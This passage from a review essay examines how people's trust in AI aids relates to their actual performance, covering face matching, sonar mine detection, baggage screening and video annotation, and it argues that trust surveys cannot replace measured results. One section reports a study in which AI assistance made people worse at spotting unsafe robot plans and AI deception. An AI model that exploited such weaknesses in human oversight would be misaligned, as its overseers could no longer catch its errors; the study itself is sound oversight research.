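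*User Performance and Trust with Network-Connected Augmented Reality Head-Worn Displays* (Furuya, Gottsacker and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up from the same laboratory with 20 participants. The figures walked back and forth, and the diamonds lagged behind them or froze, as they would with a slow or broken network connection. Both kinds of error made people slower and less accurate and lowered their opinion of the system. But as the errors grew, the ratings did not closely follow the decline in performance, and Furuya and colleagues conclude that people are poor judges of how much such errors affect them.

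### Face matching, where trust paid off

The best evidence that trust can go with better performance is *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024). In its main experiment, 160 people recruited online decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They judged 40 pairs alone, then 40 pairs while seeing the answers of a simulated face-recognition system. Participants knew that the system was right on 95% of pairs.

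Average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%. Before the aided pairs, the team asked everyone whether they trusted the system to help them. The median improvement was 10 percentage points among the 130 people who said yes and 6.25 points among the 30 who said no.

A finer measure gave the same result. The team subtracted each person's confidence in their own ability from their trust in the system. This difference had a correlation of 0.32 with how much of the possible improvement the person achieved, compared with 0.18 for the trust rating alone.

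Because people gave these ratings before they used the system, their success with it can't have caused their trust. The team's earlier data, from 101 people, couldn't rule this out. Those who said afterwards that they would choose a computer's help again had improved by 12.9 points, compared with 5.6 points for those who preferred a human partner, but the first group may have preferred the computer because it had helped them.

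A smaller weakness of the newer comparison is that the people who trusted the system seem to have started out slightly less accurate, which left them more room to improve. The difference in starting accuracy was not statistically significant, and the correlation of 0.32 partly accounts for it because it is based on improvement as a share of the improvement possible.

Trust also made people worse at catching the system's mistakes. Each person saw two pairs that the system got wrong. Without its answer on the screen, people who trusted the system and people who did not both judged about 78% of such pairs correctly. When the wrong answer was shown, the figure fell to 53% among those who trusted the system and 67% among those who did not. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and two pairs per person is very little data, but the result matches the pattern in the Paderborn experiment.

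Even the trusting group did worse on average than the system alone. Any participant could have scored 95% by copying the system's answers, but 86 of the 160 scored lower. Participants seem to have expected this, since they predicted on average that they would get 81.5% right with the system's help, even though they knew it was right 95% of the time. However, 15 people judged every aided pair correctly, accepting all of the system's correct answers and overruling both of its mistakes.

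### Why trust paid off there and not with the mines

A simple model explains why trust should go with performance when the aid is much better than the person. Suppose someone follows the aid on a fraction *t* of cases, without knowing when it is right, and uses their own judgement on the rest. As before, *a* is the aid's accuracy and *U* is the person's unaided accuracy. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = U + t\,(a - U)$$

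In face matching, the system's accuracy *a* is 0.95 and people's unaided accuracy *U* is about 0.82. Someone who never follows the system scores about 82%, someone who follows it half the time scores about 88.5%, and someone who always follows it scores 95%. If people with more trust follow the system more often, they will do better, even if they cannot tell when it is wrong.

In the mine experiment, *a* was 0.83 and *U*, measured in the second unaided block, was 0.84. Someone who always followed the detector would score one percentage point lower than someone who never did, so even large differences in trust between people could have almost no effect on their accuracy.

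The 13-point gap in face matching is the share of pairs on which always copying the system corrects a person's error, minus the share on which it introduces one. If the system's mistakes are unrelated to the person's, copying corrects an error on about 17% of pairs (0.95 × 0.18) and introduces one on about 4% (0.05 × 0.82). For the mines, the same calculation gives errors corrected on 13% of images and introduced on 14%.

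A person could have done much better than 84% on the mines by following the detector only on the images where it was right. But that requires telling good advice from bad, and being generally trusting doesn't give a person that ability. This also limits what an airport or a hospital can learn from the face-matching result. If an aid is so accurate that the best policy is to copy it, the person who copies it adds nothing, as Carragher and colleagues point out. The main reason to keep a person involved is to catch the aid's mistakes, and the people who trusted it most were worse at that.

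The model describes differences between people who use the same aid. It does not predict how trust changes when the aid itself gets worse, which the other experiments mostly tested. None of those experiments showed a clear fall in performance without a fall in trust. The mine experiment came closest. With the setting that raised many false alarms, sensitivity was lower than it later was without the aid, but trust was no lower than with the other setting. More often, trust fell while performance did not, or both fell.

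| Experiment | People | Aid's accuracy | Performance | Trust | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines in sonar images, Knocton and colleagues | 70, from a university | 83%, with few or many false alarms | About the same with both settings; no better than later unaided work | Same with both settings; higher if told the false-alarm rate | Information raised trust but not performance |
| Drone collision warnings, Jackson and colleagues | 68 | Imperfect; prone to misses or to false alarms | – | Fell about equally with both | Equal trust, different behaviour |
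| Seabed threats, Smith and colleagues | 36 trained military personnel | Secret | No better with the aid; steady overnight | Fell overnight; distrust steady | Trust fell, performance held |
| Armoured vehicles, Wilson and colleagues | 22 drone operators | 90% or 70% | – | No difference on either questionnaire | Evidence on trust only |
| Image classification, *Interacting with fallible AI* | 131 | 90%, falling to 45%, then 90% | Fell, then recovered | Fell during the poor stretch; distrust rose | Both fell |
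| Failing automation, *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* | 19 students | Failed for up to three of six minutes | Steering worsened from two minutes of failure | Fell after one minute, then levelled off | Both fell, at different points |
| Misplaced or jittering markers, Gottsacker and colleagues | 18 | Right figure, wrong position | Worse mainly when people used the markers alone | Fell with each degree | Trust fell, performance mostly held |
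| Lagging or frozen markers, Furuya and colleagues | 20 | Right figure, late or frozen position | Slower, with more errors | Fell | Both fell, but not in step |
| Face matching, Carragher and colleagues | 160 | 95% | Rose from 82% to 91% | 130 of 160 trusted the aid beforehand | People who trusted more gained more |

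## Why performance and trust come apart

The main explanation for why people keep trusting a detector that harms their work is a short argument:

1. People judge a detector by the errors they notice.
2. They fail to notice some of the errors that harm their work.
3. Their trust can therefore outlast their good performance.

Performance and trust can diverge, but how often they do depends on what people notice and how much harm an error can do unnoticed.

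### Do people judge a detector by the errors they notice?

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which people rate their trust after every answer. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people looked at a series of images and later had to pick out the ones they had seen, over 40 trials. In each trial they chose alone, received a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again, and rated their trust. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the person's final choice was also wrong, but a baggage screener often never learns whether a choice was right.

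Errors also seem to affect trust more than correct answers do. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found this when they had people supervise a system with the help of an aid that diagnosed faults. A single error that people notice could therefore undo the effect of several correct answers.

But noticing a flaw doesn't always lower trust. The people counting fish slowed down when boxes were out of place, so they probably noticed, yet their trust didn't clearly drop. A box that covers half a fish still marks a real fish, so someone who only has to count may not regard it as a mistake.

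Trust can also change for reasons unrelated to the detector's errors. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008), people searched a simulated office building with the help of two aids. The reliability of one aid affected how reliable people thought the other was and how much they relied on it. The size and direction of this effect depended on whether people believed the aids were two humans, two similar robots or two different robots. A screener's trust in a detector might likewise change if the airport installed an unreliable one beside it.

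So people judge a detector partly by the errors they notice, provided those errors seem to matter for the job.

### Which errors go unnoticed?

A user can check a false alarm at a glance but has to search for a missed target, so misses are the errors most likely to go unnoticed. In the letter-search experiments, people found between 19% and 67% of the Ts the model had left unmarked, depending on the group. Those who overlooked one of these Ts never learned that both they and the model had missed it.

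The model caused only some of these oversights, however. Suppose it leaves 100 Ts unmarked and people find 40 of them, when they would have found 74 without its help. They fail to notice 60 of the model's errors, but they would have overlooked 26 of those Ts anyway, so the model caused the other 34 oversights.

These experiments support the claim that unnoticed errors can do harm, but they give less support to the conclusion that such errors lead people to overrate the model. In Matzen's Experiment 2, more than twice as many people underrated the model as overrated it. If unnoticed errors usually led people to overrate a model, more people should have overrated it than underrated it.

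One reason may be that people only need to notice a few errors. If a user finds each missed target with probability *p*, and each find is independent of the others, the chance of noticing none of *m* missed targets is

$$(1-p)^m$$

If *p* is 0.4, a user has a 60% chance of overlooking a single missed target, but only an 8% chance of overlooking all five if the detector misses five. In the group where half of the fish had no box, *m* was large, so practically everyone must have noticed some of the misses. This fits the collapse of trust in that group.

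The argument therefore predicts lasting trust only when errors are rare or hard to see, and the fish experiment tested neither case.

Both conditions also limit the harm. Suppose a detector leaves 1% of objects unmarked, and people find 40% of those instead of 74%. The share of all objects that people find drops by only 0.34 percentage points. One overlooked pistol can still be a disaster, but an airport would never notice such a small change in its average scores.

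People often miss hard-to-see objects even without a detector. When a detector fails to mark one, they do worse than they would with a perfect detector, but not much worse than they would unaided. A detector can seriously harm performance without anyone noticing only if it fails to mark objects that people could have found themselves but no longer look for.

### Less looking where trust is high

Some eye-tracking evidence suggests that people who trust automation look less often at the task it monitors. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments that recorded where people looked while automation monitored a system for them. It distinguished trust based on how well the automation performs (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it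 (purpose). People with more performance-based trust looked at the monitored task less often. The analysis found no such link for the other two kinds of trust, though three experiments could easily miss a weak one.

This suggests a loop in which a screener who trusts the detector searches the unmarked parts of a bag less, finds fewer of its misses, and so has little reason to trust it less. As with the letter searchers' estimates, searching little could also be what leads to a high opinion of the detector. To separate the two, researchers could require a random half of participants to search every image fully before the boxes appear, then see whether their trust falls faster than the other half's.

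People can trust a detector without becoming careless. A baggage screener might rate it highly and still search every bag. *Interacting with fallible AI* treats trust and distrust as related but separate attitudes, so someone can have a good deal of both and use an aid while double-checking what it reports. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau, in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, argue that measures of trust and reliance are not enough to capture this mix of trust and distrust, and look for signs of it in people's visual attention.

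### Obvious errors

An error that is easy to see is also easy to correct. The user ignores a box drawn around a rock or adds an unmarked fish to the count, so the error has little effect on the result. It can still greatly reduce trust, which explains why people may distrust a detector that is helping them.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain from Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even the reliable versions.

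Students who were told why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. Explaining a detector's mistakes to airport screeners might therefore stop them from rejecting a good detector, but it could also make them trust a bad one too much.

Trust also depends on which errors people see. Two later target-detection experiments varied whether an aid erred on easy trials or only on difficult ones. People whose aid erred on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. In the second experiment, misses and false alarms had similar effects.

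This reaction would make sense toward a human colleague, because someone who overlooks a pistol in plain view will probably also overlook one behind a laptop. But a detector may do poorly on images that people find easy and well on ones they find hard.

Suppose half of the bags are easy and half are difficult. A screener judges 99% of the easy bags and 60% of the difficult ones correctly, while her detector judges 80% of the easy ones and 90% of the difficult ones correctly. Alone, she gets 79.5% right. If she used her own judgement on the easy bags and followed the detector on the difficult ones, she would get 94.5% right. The detector's errors on easy bags needn't lower her accuracy, because she can see them. But if they lead her to ignore the detector on difficult bags, her accuracy stays at 79.5%, 15 percentage points lower than if she had followed it there.

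Later work only partly confirms that people lose more trust in an aid when it fails at something they got right themselves. In the memory experiment with 75 people, a wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the person had already chosen correctly without help, but the difference was only marginally significant. Ross found that after an obvious error, people were less willing to agree with a human teammate than with a robot that had made the same error. Holding machines to a higher standard therefore does not fully explain why obvious errors damage trust so much.

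### Judging a detector without feedback

Screeners rarely find out whether they were right about a bag, and neither the letter searchers nor, apparently, the fish counters received feedback. They could still judge the detector by how often it agreed with them. If the person is right with probability *U*, the detector is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, then on yes-or-no questions

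$$\text{agreement} = aU + (1-a)(1-U)$$

If a person and a detector make independent errors, a person who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90%-accurate detector on 74% of images and with a 60%-accurate detector on 56%. People can therefore use agreement to tell better advisers from worse ones without feedback.

When a person and a detector make the same mistakes, how often they agree is a poor guide to how much she should trust it. If both are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of images. If they err on exactly the same images, they agree on all of them, so the detector would look perfect to her even though it adds nothing to what she already knows.

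Feedback should help with this, and *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) tested whether it does. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors, using the length of vertical bars in a picture to decide whether to reject a product. After judging 60 pictures alone, they judged 200 more with an aid that showed a red "sort out" or green "pass" signal. Half of the students had a good aid and half a poor one. While using the aid, half of each group learned after every decision whether they had been right.

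The table gives sensitivity (*d′*) and trust on a five-point scale.

| | Good aid | Poor aid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the aid's signals that were right | 90% | 70% |
| Sensitivity of the aid alone | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| Sensitivity of people alone | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Sensitivity with the aid, no feedback | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Sensitivity with the aid and feedback | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Trust afterwards, no feedback | 3.3 | 2.4 |
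| Trust afterwards, with feedback | 3.4 | 2.1 |

Feedback made the good aid much more useful. For someone with no bias towards either answer, a rise in sensitivity from 2.0 to 2.5 increases accuracy from about 84% to 89%. But feedback had no significant effect on trust according to the article's results section, although the abstract says that it increased trust. Performance improved because the students followed the good aid more closely, even though they didn't say that they trusted it more.

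### Trust weighed against self-confidence

Wiczorek and Meyer also tested the idea that people follow an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves. If this were true, trust and performance would diverge whenever people misjudged their own ability.

The results did not fit this account. Students rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 3.5 after working alone. After training with the aids, they rated their trust in the good aid at about the same level, even though it was far more accurate than they were, and their trust in the poor aid at only 2.5. Students with the poor aid should have ignored it, since they trusted it less than their own decisions, but they followed it to some extent and did significantly worse than they had alone.

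Self-confidence also did not predict how much students followed the aid or how well they did with it. Trust predicted how much they relied on green signals (correlation 0.31) and their sensitivity with the aid (0.32). However, these correlations were calculated across all students, including both those with the good aid and those with the poor one. Students with the good aid trusted it more and got better results, which could create both correlations even if trust made no difference among students with the same aid.

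Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the job as teamwork, and so feel they should make some use of an aid they are given but also contribute something themselves. This would explain why people used the poor aid too much and the good one too little, but the experiment did not test it directly.

I am not convinced that the students relied on the poor aid too much. If its errors were unrelated to theirs, its signals carried some new information, and an ideal user would have given them a little weight. I roughly calculate that such a user would have been correct 84% of the time, compared with 81% without the aid. Based on the published averages, the students adjusted their willingness to reject a product by about the ideal amount. Yet their accuracy was only about 79%, so something else must have made their judgements worse. They may have been tired, since the 200 pictures with the aid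 always came after the 60 without it, or they may have looked at the bars less carefully once a signal was on the screen.

### Wrong advice can make people more confident

De Witte and colleagues propose that people judge a detector by how well they think they have done themselves. If so, anything that makes people overconfident in their own answers could also keep their trust in the detector from falling.

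Wrong advice can have this effect. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong. Participants could answer or decline, and some could ask the model for advice.

In the experiment that measured confidence, which had 812 participants, people without AI got 28% of the questions right, while people who could ask the AI got 10% right. Average confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it. Another group gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. In that group, people with AI got 17% right, but their confidence was still 74.

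The AI's advice affected people even when they hadn't asked for it. In a later experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a detector's boxes do. With no money at stake, people declined to answer 35% of the questions without the AI and 1% when its answer was on the screen.

According to Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern earlier in 2026. They secretly varied whether an AI was right, and people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. Time pressure and payment for accuracy did not remove the effect.

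AI advice can also lower people's confidence. In *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, Salvador (2026) reports an experiment with 440 people in which a supposed AI disagreed with their judgement. Their confidence fell, and it fell more among those who rejected the advice.

The two results are compatible. Most people have no firm memory of a uniform in a film, so the AI gave them an answer they didn't already have. In the 440-person experiment, participants had already formed a view when the AI contradicted it.

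I expect an object detector's misses to work more like the film questions. When a screener glances at a cluttered bag and sees nothing suspicious, the absence of a box seems to confirm her judgement. A false alarm contradicts what she sees and should make her less sure. If so, misses would leave her wrong and confident. But none of these experiments involved detection, and they measured people's confidence in their answers, not their trust in the AI.

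The timing of advice may also matter. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people flew over a landscape in virtual reality as if from a drone and classified objects on the ground as targets or non-targets. The aiming mark over each object turned red or blue to show how an AI had classified it. One version of the AI was faster but less accurate than the other.

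When the AI was right, people were right 87% of the time with the fast version and 90% with the slow one. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 50% and 61%. Baker's team explains that the delay gave people time to form their own impression, and calls the response to the fast version "blind compliance".

That description goes too far, because someone who blindly followed a wrong signal would be wrong every time, and these people were still right about half the time. The two versions differed in accuracy as well as speed, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

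Baker and colleagues also combined individual answers into simulated teams. Teams of eight reached 100% accuracy when the slow AI gave wrong signals, but only 74% when the fast AI did, because the fast AI's signals led many people into the same mistake. Hospitals and airports sometimes ask for a second opinion to catch errors, but it is less useful if both people have seen the same wrong signal.

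### Counting the same evidence twice

Besides making the same mistakes, a person and a detector can rely on the same evidence. A screener might suspect a knife because of a thin, bright line in the X-ray, and the detector might mark the spot because of the same line. If she treats the mark as independent confirmation, she counts the line twice, an error economists call correlation neglect.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of it. A person has to choose between two equally likely answers, such as "knife" and "no knife". She and the AI each have a number of clues, and the model describes them with five quantities:

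- The person's capability, *τ*<sub>H</sub>, is how informative her clues are taken together.
- The AI's capability, *τ*<sub>A</sub>, is the same for its clues.
- Overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. It runs from 0 to 1.
- Awareness, *α*, is how well she allows for the overlap. At 1 she allows for it fully, and at 0 she treats all of the AI's clues as new.
- Trust, *β*, is how much weight she gives the AI relative to what she believes its evidence deserves. At 1 she gives it full weight, below 1 she discounts it, and above 1 she exaggerates it.

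"Trust" here means how much weight a person gives the AI's evidence when making a decision, so it is closer to reliance than to an attitude that a questionnaire could measure.

When the person ignores overlap completely (*α* = 0), the model gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_H + \beta\,\tau_A}{\sqrt{2\left(\tau_H + \beta^2\tau_A + 2\beta\lambda\tau_A\right)}}\right)$$

Φ is the inverse of the *z* used for sensitivity, and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The last term under the square root is the penalty for double counting. It grows with both overlap and trust, and disappears when the AI's clues are all new.

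For example, take a person with a capability of 1, who is right 76.0% of the time alone, and two detectors with a capability of 0.5, which are each right 69.1% of the time alone. One shares 90% of its clues with her and the other shares 10%. The formula gives her accuracy with each:

| Weight given to the detector (*β*) | Overlap 90% | Overlap 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| 1 | 75.3% | 79.9% |
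| 2 | 74.1% | 78.5% |

With the detector that mostly repeats her own clues, more trust makes her less accurate. At a weight of 1 she already does worse than she would alone, though by less than a percentage point. With the detector that brings mostly new clues, raising the weight from 0.25 to 1 improves her accuracy by almost two points, and it falls again only when her trust is exaggerated. The detectors are equally accurate, so a buyer couldn't tell from their scores on a test set which deserves more trust.

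Double counting also makes the person too sure of her answer, because she believes she has more evidence than she does. And a detector that uses most of the same clues will usually agree with her. Without feedback, she could become more confident, keep trusting the detector, and do slightly worse than she would alone.

This result is theoretical, and it did not appear in the data that Kong's team examined. The data came from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older language models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. In the 2,199 pairs of answers the team analysed, AI raised accuracy from 61% to 82%. Workers gave the AI only about 0.29 of the ideal weight, so their main problem was too little trust. Estimated overlap was low, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data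 ruled out the assumption that workers ignored this overlap completely.

Overlap could well be higher in object detection, where the person and the program look at the same image. But in the model, a person who ignores overlap and gives a detector full weight can do worse than she would alone only if she already has more than half of its clues.

Kong and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if workers had weighed the AI's answer against their own according to how likely each was to be right. This raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. According to the team, this is because real workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, which the simulation could not. A bounding box comes with no reasoning, so a screener has to look at the bag to check whether the box is right.

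## What to measure when judging AI assistance

An airport trying out a detector can survey its screeners in an afternoon about whether they trust it. Testing whether they catch more weapons with it takes test bags, a comparison group and probably several weeks, so the airport may be tempted to rely on the survey instead.

The argument against doing so has three steps:

1. People use a detector to get better results, such as more accurate counts or fewer overlooked items.
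2. Trust ratings can stay level when results get worse, and they can drop when results are still better than without the detector.
3. A trust rating therefore cannot replace a measurement of the results.

"Results" should include speed and effort, since a detector that only makes a monotonous job less tiring may still be worth buying. The evidence for step 2 is uneven. The fish counters clearly distrusted detectors that were helping them, but the best example of trust staying level while results got worse is that they worked more slowly when the boxes were shifted. Either mismatch is enough to support the conclusion, because a buyer who sees only the trust rating can't tell whether one has occurred.

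People can also misjudge their own performance. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment by the research organisation METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, but surveying the developers instead of timing them would have suggested that the tools sped them up.

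### What trust ratings are good for

A detector helps only when people use it. If it raises accuracy by ten points but screeners leave it on for only 30% of bags, the average gain is about three points. Raees and Papangelis call trust fundamental to people's willingness to adopt automated systems, so a hospital that ignores trust may buy accurate software that its staff don't use.

Trust is worth measuring as well as results, but people don't always prefer the tool that helps them most. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023), 78 professional annotators drew boxes around faces in videos so that the faces could be blurred for privacy. Annotators who started from an AI's boxes were faster and more accurate than those who drew every box by hand. The annotators who had used the AI later did the same work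 without it, and then said they preferred the manual method in several respects. They may have favoured the method they had used last, but a manager who followed their preference would have dropped a tool that saved time.

People can also give better ratings to designs that encourage over-reliance. According to *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), Buçinca and colleagues found that interfaces that made people think harder reduced over-reliance on AI but got worse ratings than low-effort ones. An employer worried that staff will ignore the detector can check how often they switch it off.

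Trust ratings can help rank two detectors, but they can't show whether either is better than none. The experiments reviewed by Patton and Wickens showed that average trust responds to reliability, so if screeners rate their trust in one detector at 70 and in another at 40, the first probably makes fewer errors that they can see. Judging whether a detector is better than none requires an unaided baseline, which exists for performance but not for trust, because nobody can rate their trust in a detector they don't have. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), which tested AI advice about people's incomes, therefore didn't ask its control group about trust.

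The most practical objection is that in the field there is often no ground truth. If a screener clears a bag and nobody opens it, the airport never learns whether she was right. But her trust rating can't provide that information, because she never learns it either.

An airport can establish the correct answers by sending through bags that its own staff have packed with known items. Xu and colleagues did so by combining the annotators' boxes into a consensus, which an expert then reviewed. For each video, they used equal numbers of manual and AI-assisted submissions. This balance matters because people who have all seen the same detector's boxes may all overlook the same face. Both methods cover only a sample of the work, but they measure what people answering the survey can only guess.

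Trust ratings are still useful alongside performance measurements. A sudden drop in trust may mean that staff have noticed a problem and could start working around the detector. High trust with poor accuracy on the detector's errors suggests that staff need practice in catching them. If trust is low but results are good, showing staff the results may help.

### When the average barely moves

Measured performance can also mislead if we only look at the average. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. People judged, for example, whether a robot's plan was unsafe or whether an AI was being deceptive.

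Some people worked alone, some saw up to three candidate answers from the model Sonnet, each with a short reason, and some worked through smaller questions that the model Gemini had already mostly filled in. The human answer to each item was the most common answer among three people.

| Kind of help | All items, alone → with help | Items the AI got wrong, alone → with help | Items the AI got right |
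|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Seeing candidate answers hardly changed people's overall accuracy, but they were right on only 20.6% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% when they worked alone. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, so the 7.3-point gain on those items added about 4.8 points to people's overall accuracy. The 16.1-point loss on the rest subtracted about 5.6 points, nearly cancelling the gain.

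Help also changed which errors people made, which the average didn't show. Alone, they recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe robot plans. With help, they recognised 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the kind of help, while their accuracy on safe plans went up. For someone whose job is to stop unsafe plans, that improvement doesn't make up for missing more of the unsafe ones.

Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. In the deception task, when Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong and another on the list was right, only 11% of the people who picked from the list chose the right one, even though they didn't know which answer Sonnet favoured.

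The experiment can't prove that the help caused the drop. Shi and colleagues recruited the groups separately and have no record of random assignment. They also defined the AI's errors by the models' answers in a separate test, which may differ from what people saw on the screen. Still, the drop was large with both kinds of help. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues report something similar for people checking published research. Most outcomes were no worse with AI assistance, but people detected fewer major errors.

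### Testing people with wrong advice

Researchers can find such losses by looking separately at cases in which the AI is wrong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a stress test that does this and tries it on data from five earlier experiments with 1,074 people. In the simpler form of the test, people answer, see wrong advice, and answer again. The change in their accuracy measures the damage done by the advice.

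In two of the experiments, each person made 24 judgements and received wrong advice on five of them. In one, 244 non-experts judged art, and in the other, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged skin conditions.

| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy after wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice (RAIR) | 0.31 | 0.10 |
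| Right first answers kept despite wrong advice (RSR) | 0.67 | 0.85 |

The dermatology group lost less than half as much accuracy. These experts may have been reluctant to change their minds rather than better at spotting bad advice, since they also corrected only a tenth of their own mistakes when the advice was right. Among the art judges, those who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse on the 19 cases where it was right (correlation −0.42). Liu therefore recommends always reporting performance with good advice next to performance with bad advice. Otherwise, an interface could score well on bad advice by discouraging people from using the AI at all.

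In an experiment on trip planning, people's accuracy after wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task. Their accuracy before the advice had varied almost as much, and the advice lowered the average by only 1.6 points. Without the first answers, the final scores would have greatly exaggerated how much vulnerability to wrong advice differed between versions.

Another experiment gave people a tutorial on logical reasoning. Those who had misjudged their own performance became better at judging it, but the tutorial made no clear difference to accuracy when the advice was wrong. Better self-assessment, like trust, is therefore not a substitute for measuring people's results.

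The other form of the test follows people over time. In a chess experiment, the AI's advice went from 80% to 20% reliable after 20 moves. People had chosen good moves 69.6% of the time over the last ten of those. This fell to 20.8% over the next five moves and recovered to 32.8% over the five after that. Liu divides both later figures by the earlier one and averages them:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.208}{0.696} + \frac{0.328}{0.696}\right) \approx 0.385$$

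People kept less than 40% of the performance they had achieved with good advice. This score combines the loss of good help with the harm from bad help, so it can't show by itself whether people did worse than they would have alone.

Morey, Rayo and Woods use a related method called Joint Activity Testing, in which people and AI work together on cases where the AI does well, moderately or badly. In their largest example, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI's prediction of the risk of an emergency, with AI notes on the patient's data, or with both.

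Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A loss of more than 100% presumably means they were more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

Morey and colleagues point out that the algorithm performed poorly on cases that nurses found easy on their own. Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would have suggested that each could make up for the other's weaknesses. In practice, the algorithm's misleading predictions cancelled the nurses' strengths. If such predictions were rare, a hospital's average performance could still look excellent.

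### IoU, F1 or recall?

Developers usually can't test every version of a detector on people, so they need a score that at least roughly indicates which versions will help users more. de Witte and colleagues recommend prioritizing F1 over IoU when people will see the boxes. When their participants counted fish, misplaced boxes hurt accuracy and trust less than false alarms or missed targets did. They add that small mistakes in the hand-drawn annotations can change IoU a lot.

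People's judgements of which boxes are good also differ from IoU scores. In *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error*, Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues (2022) showed pairs of boxes to more than 70 people. Both boxes in a pair had the same IoU, but one was too small and the other too large. At IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, people preferred the large box. At 0.9 they mostly had no preference, probably because the boxes looked nearly the same. For objects with a clear front and back, they preferred a box shifted towards the front. The participants were researchers and their acquaintances, so screeners might choose differently.

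IoU can also differ between boxes that people struggle to tell apart. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites a finding that it is hard to train people to see the difference between IoU values of 0.3 and 0.7.

But F1 depends on an IoU cut-off, and a strict cut-off heavily penalises slightly misplaced boxes. Anyone following the Delft team's advice should therefore choose a lenient one, unless the user needs to know exactly where the object is.

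F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, and the face-annotation experiment is a good argument against that. Xu and colleagues compared a "restrained" AI, set for high precision, with a "zealous" one, set for high recall. An annotator could remove a false face from a whole video with two clicks, but adding a missing one required drawing a box and adjusting it over many frames.

| | F1 of the AI alone | F1 after people's corrections | Hours per 30-second video |
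|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 94.5% | 1.05 |
| High-precision AI | 93.4% | 96.9% | 0.91 |
| High-recall AI | 90.9% | 96.8% | 0.73 |

A buyer who compared F1 scores would have picked the high-precision AI. But annotators took 25% longer with it, reached about the same F1 and found fewer faces. Missing faces is the more serious failing when one visible face can identify a person. When everyone later worked without AI, those who had used the high-precision version were slower than the other groups. They also found fewer faces than those who had used the high-recall version, perhaps because they had come to see its incomplete boxes as good enough.

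The comparison is imperfect because the team had designed the software behind the high-recall AI for human users, for instance by removing boxes that appeared for only a few frames. This may account for some of the time saved.

An invented example shows why the time needed to correct each type of error matters. Two detectors search for 100 objects. One has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.80, and the other has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.95, so both have an F1 of 0.87. The high-precision detector makes about 4 false alarms and 20 misses, and the high-recall detector makes about 24 false alarms and 5 misses. If a person needs 2 seconds to reject a false alarm and 20 seconds to add a missed object, correcting the high-precision detector takes about 408 seconds and correcting the high-recall one takes about 148. The high-precision detector is faster to correct only if rejecting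 a false alarm takes more than about three quarters as long as adding a missed object.

A false alarm at an airport may mean unpacking a bag, but one at a school brought armed police. The fish counters also did slightly worse with false alarms than with missed targets. So recall doesn't deserve extra weight in every job. Developers should watch users correct each kind of error, as Xu's team did in its pilot studies, and set the weights based on what they observe.

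### A plan for testing one detector

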